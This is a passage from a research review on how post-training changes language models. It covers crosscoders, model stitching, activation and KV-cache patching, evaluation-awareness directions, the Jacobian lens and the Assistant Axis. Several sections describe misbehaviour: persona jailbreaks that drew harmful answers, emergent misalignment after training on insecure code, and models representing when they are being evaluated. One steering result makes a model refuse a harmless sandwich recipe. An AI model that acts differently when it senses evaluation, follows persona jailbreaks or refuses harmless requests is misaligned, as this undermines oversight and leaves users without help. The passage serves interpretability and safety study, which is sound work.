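Minder and colleagues ranked the 3,176 chosen latents from each crosscoder by relative norm difference to test whether the chat-specific ones mattered most. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half ranked as more chat-specific closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the half ranked as more chat-specific did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well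 as the top half in the BatchTopK crosscoder. This is good evidence that latent scaling identifies differences that affect behaviour.

The gap was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens as over full responses. Minder and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who had found the same concentration in early tokens in 2024. As in Lin and colleagues' token comparisons, part of the reason is that the base model is given the chat model's answer so far, so it has more context for predicting later tokens.

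The percentages apply only to differences present at layer 13. The hybrid always used the chat model's later layers, so it included any changes post-training made to those layers even with no latents added. The experiment therefore can't show that a few thousand latents turn a base model into most of a chat model.

The crosscoder also misses much of the difference at layer 13. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) tested its reconstruction of the chat activation separately from the error, the part it failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, each closed about 60% of the gap, with the error closing slightly more. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the two parts must contain overlapping information. Over the first nine tokens, the reconstruction did much better than the error, so the named latents are a better guide to how an answer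 starts than to how it continues.

Dumas and colleagues got better results by training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference **h**<sup>chat</sup> − **h**<sup>base</sup>. Its reconstructions closed 88% of the gap, while its errors closed only 30%. Such an autoencoder can use its whole dictionary to describe what changed, while a crosscoder must also describe everything the two models share. A much smaller version, with 2,304 latents, closed 82% of the gap, so a fairly small dictionary may capture much of the behavioural difference at this layer. The dictionary's size does not indicate how many of the concepts are new, because a shift in the use of an old concept also appears in the difference.

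### What the latents respond to

Many of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder have a clear meaning. The table gives four examples from Minder and colleagues and from Dumas and colleagues. The brackets show each latent's highest activation on the prompt.

| Latent | What it responds to | Strong response | Weak or no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2138 | Questions about the model's own experiences, feelings and preferences | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) |
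| 14350 | False statements by the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48.0) | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
| 70149 | Requests for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" (75.8) | Harmless requests (0) |
| 20384 | Stereotypes and prejudice | "I really don't like french people!" (47.9) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) |

Others respond to jokes, requests to rewrite or summarise a text, missing information, or the length of answer the user wants. An assistant has to notice these things about a request before it answers.

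Steering with the refusal latents produced the expected kinds of refusal. Dumas and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese while adding one of these latents to its activations. The model refused on safety grounds with the latent for harmful instructions, and cited harmful stereotypes with the latent for stereotypes. This is consistent with the evidence that a single direction controls several kinds of refusal in chat models.

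Minder and colleagues also found that 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens. To test how much these positions matter, they used the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This matched or slightly beat adding the more chat-specific half of the latents at every token. A noticeable gap from the chat model remained, with a KL divergence of 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens.

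Template tokens are a natural place for post-training to change a model's behavior, since some of them come between the request and the answer. Minder and colleagues cite work by Leong and colleagues, who found that safety mechanisms in chat models also depend heavily on these tokens.

A less interesting reason for the concentration is that a base model may have seen few or no template tokens in pretraining, so its activations there may be of little use to the chat model's later layers. Some of the chat-only latents may then reflect familiarity with the format more than any change in how the model treats requests. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* left out Gemma 2's official template because it often broke the base model, and used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead. The researchers suspected that this could hide some chat-specific latents.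 Both choices affect the comparison, because the official template puts the base model at a disadvantage and plain labels remove the tokens that the chat model has learned to rely on.

### New concepts or new uses of old ones

A base model almost certainly has some way to represent that the Eiffel Tower is not in Texas. Post-training may have added a response that occurs just before the assistant replies to a user who makes an error like placing the tower in Texas. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an existing one that has become active in new contexts. Dumas and colleagues say that a crosscoder will learn chat-specific latents for existing concepts that the chat model reuses in new contexts.

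The base dictionary that Galichin and colleagues used has the opposite bias, because it has no entries for new concepts. Both studies found latents related to refusal in Gemma 2 2B, but one presents them as chat-specific and the other as repurposed. These descriptions are compatible because a latent can have an old meaning and still be absent from the base model's activations on the prompts where the chat model uses it.

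Dumas and colleagues also looked for chat-specific latents in a base autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, but the latents that scored as chat-specific had no clear meaning. The researchers suggest that template tokens may have interfered, that their dictionary may have been too small or undertrained, or that the base and chat models may differ too much. They also did not filter the latents by their effect on behaviour. The OpenAI researchers did so in their study of emergent misalignment, and Galichin and colleagues partly did so by choosing latents linked to harmful requests. A base dictionary may work better when researchers already know which behaviour they want to explain.

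Most of this evidence comes from the middle layer of a small model, and a rough experiment by Dumas and colleagues suggests what that leaves out. They replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model with those of the chat model, a few at a time, and asked the resulting model who had trained it. With half the layers replaced, the model followed instructions but could identify itself as ChatGPT from OpenAI. It named Gemma and Google only after they had replaced layers up to somewhere between 20 and 25. The middle of the chat model may represent that it is a chatbot, while later layers add which chatbot it is. A crosscoder at layer 13 would miss anything the later layers add.

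### Smaller changes and less similar models

Crosscoders have trouble with narrow fine-tuning because only a fixed number of latents can be active at once. *Delta-Crosscoder* argues that shared concepts take up nearly all of these active latents, so a small change in one behaviour rarely gets a latent of its own. The method adds a term to the training objective that rewards reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. It also divides the latents into shared latents and difference latents, and only the difference latents can help with the new term. Pairs of contrasting texts make the change easier to find.

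*Delta-Crosscoder* tests its method on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to believe false facts, avoid saying a secret word or show emergent misalignment. It also tests subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that never mention the trait. The paper reports that the method found directions that caused the new behaviour in each setting and clearly outperformed earlier methods. These models are a favourable test because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that simple averaging can detect. Success on them is weaker evidence about broad chat training, where nobody knows all the changes in advance.

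Comparing two chat models can show what a later training stage adds. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compared the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with the same model after further training with SimPO, a preference-training method similar to DPO. On LMArena, where people vote between models' answers, SimPO raised the model's rating by 20 points overall, or 15 after adjustment for style. In mathematics, the style adjustment turned a gain of 10 points into a loss of 12.

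A BatchTopK crosscoder learned no latents specific to either version, and most relative norm differences fell between 0.3 and 0.6. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that after instruction tuning, further preference training adjusts how a model uses its existing representations without adding new ones. That fits the idea of a small change, but crosscoders tend to learn shared latents, which would also make small differences hard to see.

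Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each version with the base model and found 113 latents specific to the ordinary chat version and 92 specific to the SimPO version. A language model sorted these latents into categories. They report that SimPO increased safety latents by 32.8%, language latents by 43.8% and instruction-following latents by 151.7%. These percentages are relative changes in each category's share of a small total. The published shares are consistent with safety latents rising from 18 to 19 and language latents from seven to eight. The instruction-following figure is consistent with a doubling, perhaps from one latent to two. Each comparison used a separately trained crosscoder, and retraining one could easily produce differences this small, so they don't support the conclusion that SimPO strengthened some abilities and weakened others.

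Researchers have also extended crosscoders to models with different architectures and different pretraining. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides its latents before training into one group for each model and a third group that they share. A latent in the first model's group has a direction of exactly zero in the second, and errors in reconstructing the second model don't affect it. This removes the pressure to share latents, but it also guarantees that each model will have some exclusive ones, however similar the two models are, so the researchers have to check the latents by steering.

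Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes several latents that passed. One in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, absent from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, controlled political censorship. Suppressing it made the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. This latent appeared in all five training runs. A Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in four of the five. Amplifying it produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so it may play little part in the model's usual answers. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, amplifying a latent for copyright made the model refuse to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

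The tool can flag thousands of latents, few of which may matter for safety, and as of March 2026 the researchers had not applied it to frontier models. Anthropic also says the method doesn't determine where a latent came from. This seriously limits its use for measuring the effect of post-training, because models from different companies also differ in pretraining. The researchers found a similar censorship latent in a DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter base model, so the two models may have inherited the latent from the same pretraining.

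## Where post-training acts between what a model represents and what it says

A crosscoder compares two models at one layer, so it can show that their activations differ but not at what point between the prompt and the answer the difference arises. In November 2026, Laubrock traced this by swapping layers and activations between base models and their post-trained versions. The study separates encoding, which puts a property of a text into the model's activations, from readout, which turns those activations into an answer. Post-training mostly changed the readout, and it made some judgements worse and others better.

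### Measuring sensitivity

Laubrock asked six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text and, in a separate task, whether a negated statement such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" was true. The base and post-trained models received the same plain prompt. Laubrock scored each answer as the log-probability of one answer word minus that of the other.

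Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well these scores separate the two classes, regardless of the threshold between the model's answers. Suppose positive scores mean "AI", two AI texts score 3 and −1, and two human texts score 1 and −3. The AI text scores higher in three of the four AI–human pairs, a proportion of 0.75. Then *d*′ = √2 × *z*(0.75), or about 0.95, where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

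Subtracting 5 from every score would make the model always answer "human", but *d*′ would still be 0.95. A *d*′ of 0 means the scores distinguish AI texts from human texts no better than chance. A negative value means human texts get higher AI scores than AI texts, which a general bias towards one answer cannot cause. In 23 of 36 conditions, the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so *d*′ often describes a preference too weak to change the answer.

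### Judging who wrote a text

The authorship test used 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Probes separated human from AI texts well, with a median *d*′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. A classifier that used only word frequencies did about as well, so the information was largely vocabulary and style. Yet the models' own answers were often near or below chance.

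Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average drop across the six model families was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. Gemma 3 12B's sensitivity, for example, fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries. The average drop was similar (0.29) when Laubrock included two other versions of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with all three versions. Sensitivity therefore fell on average, but not for every model and kind of text.

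Three of the base models have published checkpoints from each stage of post-training. When sensitivity fell, it usually fell during SFT. On the textbook summaries, Apertus 1.5 8B's sensitivity fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT and stayed near zero through RL and DPO.

In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, a probe trained on the newspaper segments also scored below chance on the chats, because features that mark AI text in one collection can mark human text in another. A model that applies one fixed rule to both collections could therefore do well on news and badly on chats. So a model's below-chance score does not show that its answers reverse what it represents.

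Post-training also changed how the models used a stated base rate. If the prompt raises the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge would raise its log-odds for "AI" by ln 16, about 2.77. The base models moved by 6% to 51% of that amount, while five of the six post-trained models moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times as much. Part of the increase reflects a general change, since the post-trained models also gave more extreme scores to the texts themselves.

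### Judging negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements. Laubrock used 748 pairs of true and false statements, for which the highest measurable *d*′ is 4.54. Probes reached that maximum in every base model and stayed at or near it after post-training. The table shows *d*′ for the models' answers.

| Model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
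| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Four base models failed to use information that a probe could recover perfectly, and post-training corrected their answers. The Gemma 3 results are less certain because those base models put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability on the two answer words.

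The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models may have been ignoring the word "not". Laubrock trained a probe on the same kind of statements without negation, then applied it to the negated ones. In both base models the probe reversed true and false, as it would if it detected only whether the city and country belong together. After SFT, the same kind of probe labelled the negated statements correctly. Laubrock did not test whether the base models' answers followed the probe's direction on individual statements.

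On non-negated statements about varied facts, the base models' answers were already nearly as good as the probes'. Post-training changed those answers little, which suggests that it helps most when a model represents the answer but does not use it.

### Joining the layers of two checkpoints

Laubrock looked for the weights responsible for the change by joining one checkpoint's lower layers to another's upper layers, a method called model stitching. If post-training changed only the last layers, a stitched model's judgments should resemble those of the checkpoint that supplied its upper layers.

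The lower layers mattered more for authorship. When Laubrock put the first 8 layers of the Apertus base model under the remaining 24 layers of the SFT model, *d*′ on the textbook summaries was 0.59, slightly above the base model's 0.43. With the first 8 SFT layers under 24 base layers, *d*′ was −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to bring the base model down to the SFT model's level.

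Both Apertus combinations scored outside the range of the two original checkpoints. Even a single SFT layer under the base layers raised *d*′ to 0.73. Small disturbances can easily reorder texts when a model is judging near chance, so the exact values deserve little weight. Results on the short chats were less consistent, because early base layers removed most or all of the SFT effect but the first 8 SFT layers did not produce it.

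For negated statements, the repair depended on the middle layers. In Apertus, the repair remained intact when the bottom 8 layers came from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, with a *d*′ of 4.15. With 12 base layers, *d*′ fell to 1.33, and with 16 it fell to −0.94. OLMo 2 also lost the repair between 8 and 16 base layers. Stitching shows which weights carry the difference between checkpoints, but the computation that changes the answer may happen in later layers.

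### Exchanging activations by position

Laubrock then used activation patching to find where in the prompt the change acts. The authorship prompt contained an instruction, the text, a question and a cue for the answer. At a chosen layer, Laubrock replaced one model's activations in some of these parts with the other model's. The table shows *d*′ for Apertus on the textbook summaries, with activations replaced at layer 16 of 32.

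| Positions exchanged | SFT model with base activations | Base model with SFT activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.43 |
| The text | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| The question and answer cue | 0.41 | −0.42 |

Swapping the activations at positions after the text transferred the whole difference between the models, while swapping those at the text's own positions transferred none of it. The pattern was the same in OLMo 2. However, by layer 16 the later positions already contain information from the text, so a difference that began at the text's positions could have moved to the later ones by then.

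To check this, Laubrock repeated the exchange at 12 layers. In OLMo 2, the text activations did not transfer the difference at any of them. In Apertus, they transferred roughly a quarter to two-thirds of it at some layers up to layer 12, and none of it from layer 14 onwards.

In all four models Laubrock traced, the positions after a negated statement also carried the repair from about the middle of the network onward. In earlier layers, the statement itself contributed. Giving the base model only the tuned model's activations for the statement transferred up to 82% of the repair in OLMo 2, 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma 3 12B, the instruction and question before the statement carried 90% of the repair a third of the way through the network.

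OLMo 2 is the clearest case of changed encoding. When the statement came before the question, its statement activations still transferred 75% of the repair to the base model, so the post-trained model was already encoding the negated sentence differently before it processed the question. The base model's upper layers could use the new encoding correctly without being changed.

### What this means for the superficial alignment hypothesis

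Laubrock's results mostly support the superficial alignment hypothesis as a claim about how models represent a text. At the text positions, probes trained on one checkpoint worked almost as well on the other, with an average loss in *d*′ of at most 0.15 at any depth. The chats provide the best test of this, because probe scores on the other two collections were often at their maximum, which could hide small changes. The largest loss on the chats was 0.16. At the last position of the authorship prompts, however, the loss grew to between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

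Post-training appears to change more than the last layers, since early-layer weights could make the base model judge authorship as badly as the SFT model, and middle-layer weights could repair its judgements of negation. "Superficial" is also a poor description of the effect on behaviour, because post-training took Apertus from below chance to perfect on negated statements. The stitching evidence comes mainly from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The authorship texts are not public, so outside researchers can fully repeat only the negation experiments.

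### Changing the readout with 2,000 labels

To test whether the training data determines the direction of the change, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations. He also trained some versions on about 2,000 authorship judgements of German news articles, with either correct or random labels, and another version on the same articles with a question about their topic instead of their authorship. The table gives the average *d*′ over three runs.

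| Test texts | Conversations only | Correct labels | Random labels | Topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Short chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Correct labels greatly improved the model's judgements of news and textbook summaries but pushed its judgements of the chats below chance. Probes could still recover who wrote the chats about as well as before. The model had apparently learned to use signs of AI authorship that are reliable in news but misleading in chats.

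Laubrock tested this explanation with a probe trained on news in the original base model. The probe's scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers based only on words or letter sequences predicted the answers less well than the probe did. This is good evidence that fine-tuning connected the answer to features the base model already represented.

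It does not explain why ordinary post-training makes authorship judgements worse. Training on the 20,000 conversations, which came from OLMo 2's real SFT data, did not reproduce the decline in the official SFT model, which was trained on about 940,000. Laubrock searched the full set by keyword and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. These counts fit the improvement on negation and the decline on authorship, but the search cannot show which examples caused either change.

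### Exchanging stored activations

While a model processes a prompt, each attention layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. The model uses this store, called the KV cache, to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Swapping the cache between two models therefore tests whether fine-tuning affects how a model processes the prompt or how it generates the answer.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) trained LoRA adapters for 12 narrow tasks on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They had the original models generate answers using the fine-tuned models' caches, and vice versa. The original models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment concerns later fine-tuning, not the step from base to chat model.

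Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred to the original model through the fine-tuned model's cache, and broader dispositions transferred substantially. Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none with its own cache, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far. Giving the fine-tuned models the original model's cache mostly removed these habits and dispositions.

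By contrast, the fine-tuned cache did little to help the original models extract structured records or analyse the parts of a command, so these task abilities depended mainly on the new weights during generation. Fine-tuning can therefore trigger an existing behaviour through the cached prompt, but may need to change computation during generation when the task requires a new skill.

Much of the transfer came from a few positions, especially system-prompt and template tokens. Loos and Eberle point out that these tokens were identical in every training example, so fine-tuning could store a constant signal in them. Laubrock's prompts had no template, but the change also reached the positions that cue an answer. Models relied less on their cache after full fine-tuning or training at higher learning rates, so this mechanism may matter less in ordinary post-training.

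*Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) reports that a base model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, scored 0% when asked to retrieve values from a text, usually because it restated the question. It scored 88% when given the post-trained model's cache for the first 512 tokens, although it still processed the question and generated the answer with its own weights. The base model was evidently able to return the values. The post-trained cache may have made the values easier to find, or it may simply have made the model more likely to answer.

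In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence. According to Loos and Eberle's summary, how well activations and directions transferred between base and post-trained models depended on the property and on which model was the source.

### Signs that a model is being evaluated

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tracked the distinction between deployment and evaluation through every stage of post-training in Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", to find a direction that captures this distinction. They then tested whether the direction separated real user messages from benchmark questions.

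The base models already had such a direction. It separated the prompts better after SFT and changed little in later stages. The directions from the SFT, DPO and final reasoning models had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, while the base models' directions had similarities of 0.72 and 0.83 with those from later stages. Most of Laubrock's authorship changes also occurred during SFT.

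The models' answers also showed more signs of evaluation awareness after post-training. A judge model found some sign in 0.5% of the 7-billion-parameter base model's answers and in 3.7% after SFT. In the larger model, the rate rose from 0.9% to 3.4% after SFT and reached 6.1% in the final model. Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous. Adding the direction to the activations had a greater effect on the text at each successive stage, even though the direction had stopped changing. This suggests that later training strengthened the link between the representation and the output.

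But the direction poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention an evaluation. Across the six models studied, the correlation never exceeded 0.19 and was mostly no better than for random directions. Benchmark questions also differ from user messages in topic and style, so the direction may partly detect the kind of text. In several layers of the Olmo models, the direction did worse than chance, so it is a less reliable measure than Laubrock's probes.

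### Words the model is ready to use

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined which of a model's representations it could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the model's output, both immediately and later in the text. For each layer ℓ, it averages this effect over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

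*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂**h**<sub>final,*t*′</sub> / ∂**h**<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub>], for positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

Multiplying an activation by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>, normalising the result and applying the output matrix gives a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to use, though they may not appear in the current answer.

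The researchers compared a released Claude model with its base model. In one prompt, a user reports taking either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and says "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the lens on the post-trained model gave "safe" and "safely" for the lower dose, but "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. On the base model, it gave words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

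The same difference appeared in nine prompts where users mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help. Both models replied with sympathy, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the post-trained model while it was still reading the message. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that post-training lets the model use positions in the user's message for the assistant's response, because it no longer has to predict what the user will write next.

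This is consistent with Laubrock's finding that representations of the text changed little, because a probe for authorship can keep working when post-training adds other information to the same activations. Laubrock also used prompts without a chat template, which may make a model less likely to prepare an assistant's response while processing the text.

Post-training also seems to add representations of the assistant's own behaviour. When the researchers forced Claude Sonnet 4.5 to begin an answer with an option it did not prefer, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, much more so than in the base model. The model still argued for that option 88% of the time. When it had to play another character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared in the lens at the start of its turn, but not in the base model.

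In another test, the models had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept. The concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials with the post-trained model and 17% with the base model. Gurnee and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign that the model monitors its own thinking, but they have not shown that failing to suppress the concept causes those words to appear.

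The lens can show that information has become easier for a model to express, but not that post-training created it. The base model may have represented the Tylenol dose as an overdose in a form the lens cannot detect, much as Laubrock's base models represented negation without using it in their answers. A probe for dangerous doses in both models would help distinguish the two possibilities.

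## The Assistant persona in pretrained and post-trained models

A chat model normally answers as one character, a helpful AI that speaks in the first person. Researchers call this default character the Assistant, and they call any character a model can represent and enact a persona. A base model has no default persona, but it has learned to continue text by all kinds of people, fictional characters and chatbots. Post-training may have created the Assistant from scratch or selected it from these existing personas. Experiments on open models suggest that the Assistant draws heavily on human roles the base model already represents. They do not establish whether anything besides the persona affects what a chat model does.

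### Mapping the characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the personas of three chat models in *The Assistant Axis*: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. The models answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. One question was "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model played the role fully, played it while still calling itself an AI, or didn't play it.

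A role vector is the average activation over all the tokens of a role's answers, usually at the middle layer. Full and partial performances of a role had separate vectors, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors. Lu and colleagues subtracted the overall average and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. They call the result persona space. The first 4 components accounted for 70% of the variance between roles in Gemma, compared with the first 8 in Qwen and the first 19 in Llama.

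These small numbers describe averages over many answers, and averaging removes most of what is specific to the content of each answer. In a sample of ordinary chat responses, the components of persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. The list of roles also limits what the method can find, and Lu and colleagues expect it to miss some dimensions.

The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan were at one end, and evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at the other. The roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. Later components were less similar, and Gemma's third had almost nothing in common with the other two models' third components.

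To find the Assistant in this space, Lu and colleagues recorded the models' activations as they answered the same questions with no system prompt or with one like "Respond as yourself". On a scale where the two most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1, the average activation for these answers was only 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component. On the next nine components, it was 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end.

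They then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average of all the fully played roles. Like the refusal direction, it is a difference in means. Subtracting any two different means gives a direction, but this one had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer. So the main way characters differ inside these models is roughly how much they resemble the Assistant. Some of the similarity between the axis and the first component may come from the data, because the role vectors included answers in which the model still called itself an AI.

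Steering the models along the axis changed their behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave them 50 roles that they normally play while still identifying as an AI. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen called itself Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steered further, Llama and Gemma wrote theatrical, mystical prose.

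Steering the models towards the Assistant made them much less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign them a harmful character. Without steering, these jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question asked alone. With steering, the models sometimes refused, but more often they redirected the request to something harmless.

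A mystical voice isn't necessarily the opposite of the assistant persona. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examined a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that responds to statements by an AI about being an AI. Without steering, the model made such statements in 87.5% of its answers about its identity. At moderate positive strength, a contemplative philosopher's voice replaced them, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. In Gemma 2 2B, steering a similar latent produced a coherent voice that spoke as "we". A single direction can therefore have different effects at different strengths, so a name for it may be accurate only within a certain range.

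### The Assistant Axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model, and the default Assistant was again at one end of the first component. Vectors for the same role had similarities above 0.99 between the two models, but this is weaker evidence because raw activations usually share a large common part whatever the text is about. The components are more informative because Lu and colleagues removed the average before computing them.

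But the base model was only reading answers that the chat model had written in these roles, not playing the roles itself. A bard's verses and an analyst's report differ in vocabulary, tone and layout, and any good text predictor will represent those differences. The comparison shows that the two models encode the same answers in much the same way, but not that the base model would organise its own characters along these lines, or that any of them resembles the Assistant.

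A steering experiment avoids this problem because the base models wrote the text themselves. Lu and colleagues computed the axis in the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" 400 times each at each steering strength.

Steering both models towards the Assistant produced more speakers who were therapists, consultants or other supportive professionals, and far fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

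This is better evidence that post-training built on what the models learned in pretraining, since the direction already had a related meaning in models that had never been trained as assistants. However, the characters that the direction brought out in those models were human. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human personas and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. As with refusal, some of what the models learned in pretraining may come from earlier chatbots.

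Later summaries describe the result more broadly than the paper does. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, writes that the axes extracted from base models and their post-trained counterparts looked very similar, but the paper reports that kind of comparison only for Gemma, on text written by its chat version.

### Drifting out of character

Chat models can move away from the Assistant persona during a conversation, which suggests that post-training does not erase the other characters. Lu and colleagues tested how easily this happens by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Activations stayed in the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it when the conversation resembled therapy or the simulated user pressed the model about its own nature. Lu and colleagues call this movement persona drift.

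The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. This suggests that the model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written rather than on a gradual slide, although that message itself reflects the conversation so far.

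Models can also return to the Assistant persona. In one conversation, a jailbreak led Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it consistently gave unethical advice. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, Qwen's activations moved back into the Assistant's range. It then refused a request about fake passports in half of the repeated runs.

Moving a model away from the Assistant persona made harmful answers more likely but did not guarantee them. Lu and colleagues gave a model a role in the first turn and asked it a harmful question in the second. The correlation between the model's position on the Assistant axis and its rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as a demon.

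Activation capping tests whether the position itself matters. It changes an activation **h** only when its component along the axis **v** falls below a threshold τ:

**h** ← **h** − **v** × min(**h**·**v** − τ, 0)

Suppose **v** has length one and τ is 5. If the component is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3**v** and raises the component to 5. If the component is 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Capping the component in 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using results on these tests, so the 60% figure may be somewhat optimistic.

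They conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" it there. The three models tested were not frontier models and did not use reasoning in these tests, and no real users took part. More extensive post-training might hold a model to its character more firmly.

### Post-training as selection

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out a general account that covers these results, the persona selection model. They propose that pretraining teaches a network a distribution over characters, including many guesses about what an AI assistant is like. Each post-training example then acts as evidence. If the network trains on response *y* to prompt *x*, characters who would have written *y* become more probable:

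P(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, character) × P(character)

For example, a network might start with a 90% probability that the Assistant is careful and a 10% probability that it is malicious. Suppose a careful assistant would add an unrequested security flaw 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After training on one example of such a flaw, the relative probabilities are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for careful and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for malicious, so the probability of malice rises to about 85%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would be likely to write it, and the probabilities would hardly change. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why training on insecure code causes emergent misalignment, but training on the same code with a prompt that requests it does not.

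Post-training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant rather than one fixed character, so later context can still change which version appears. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting a chat model's behaviour by asking what the Assistant, as the network represents it, would do.

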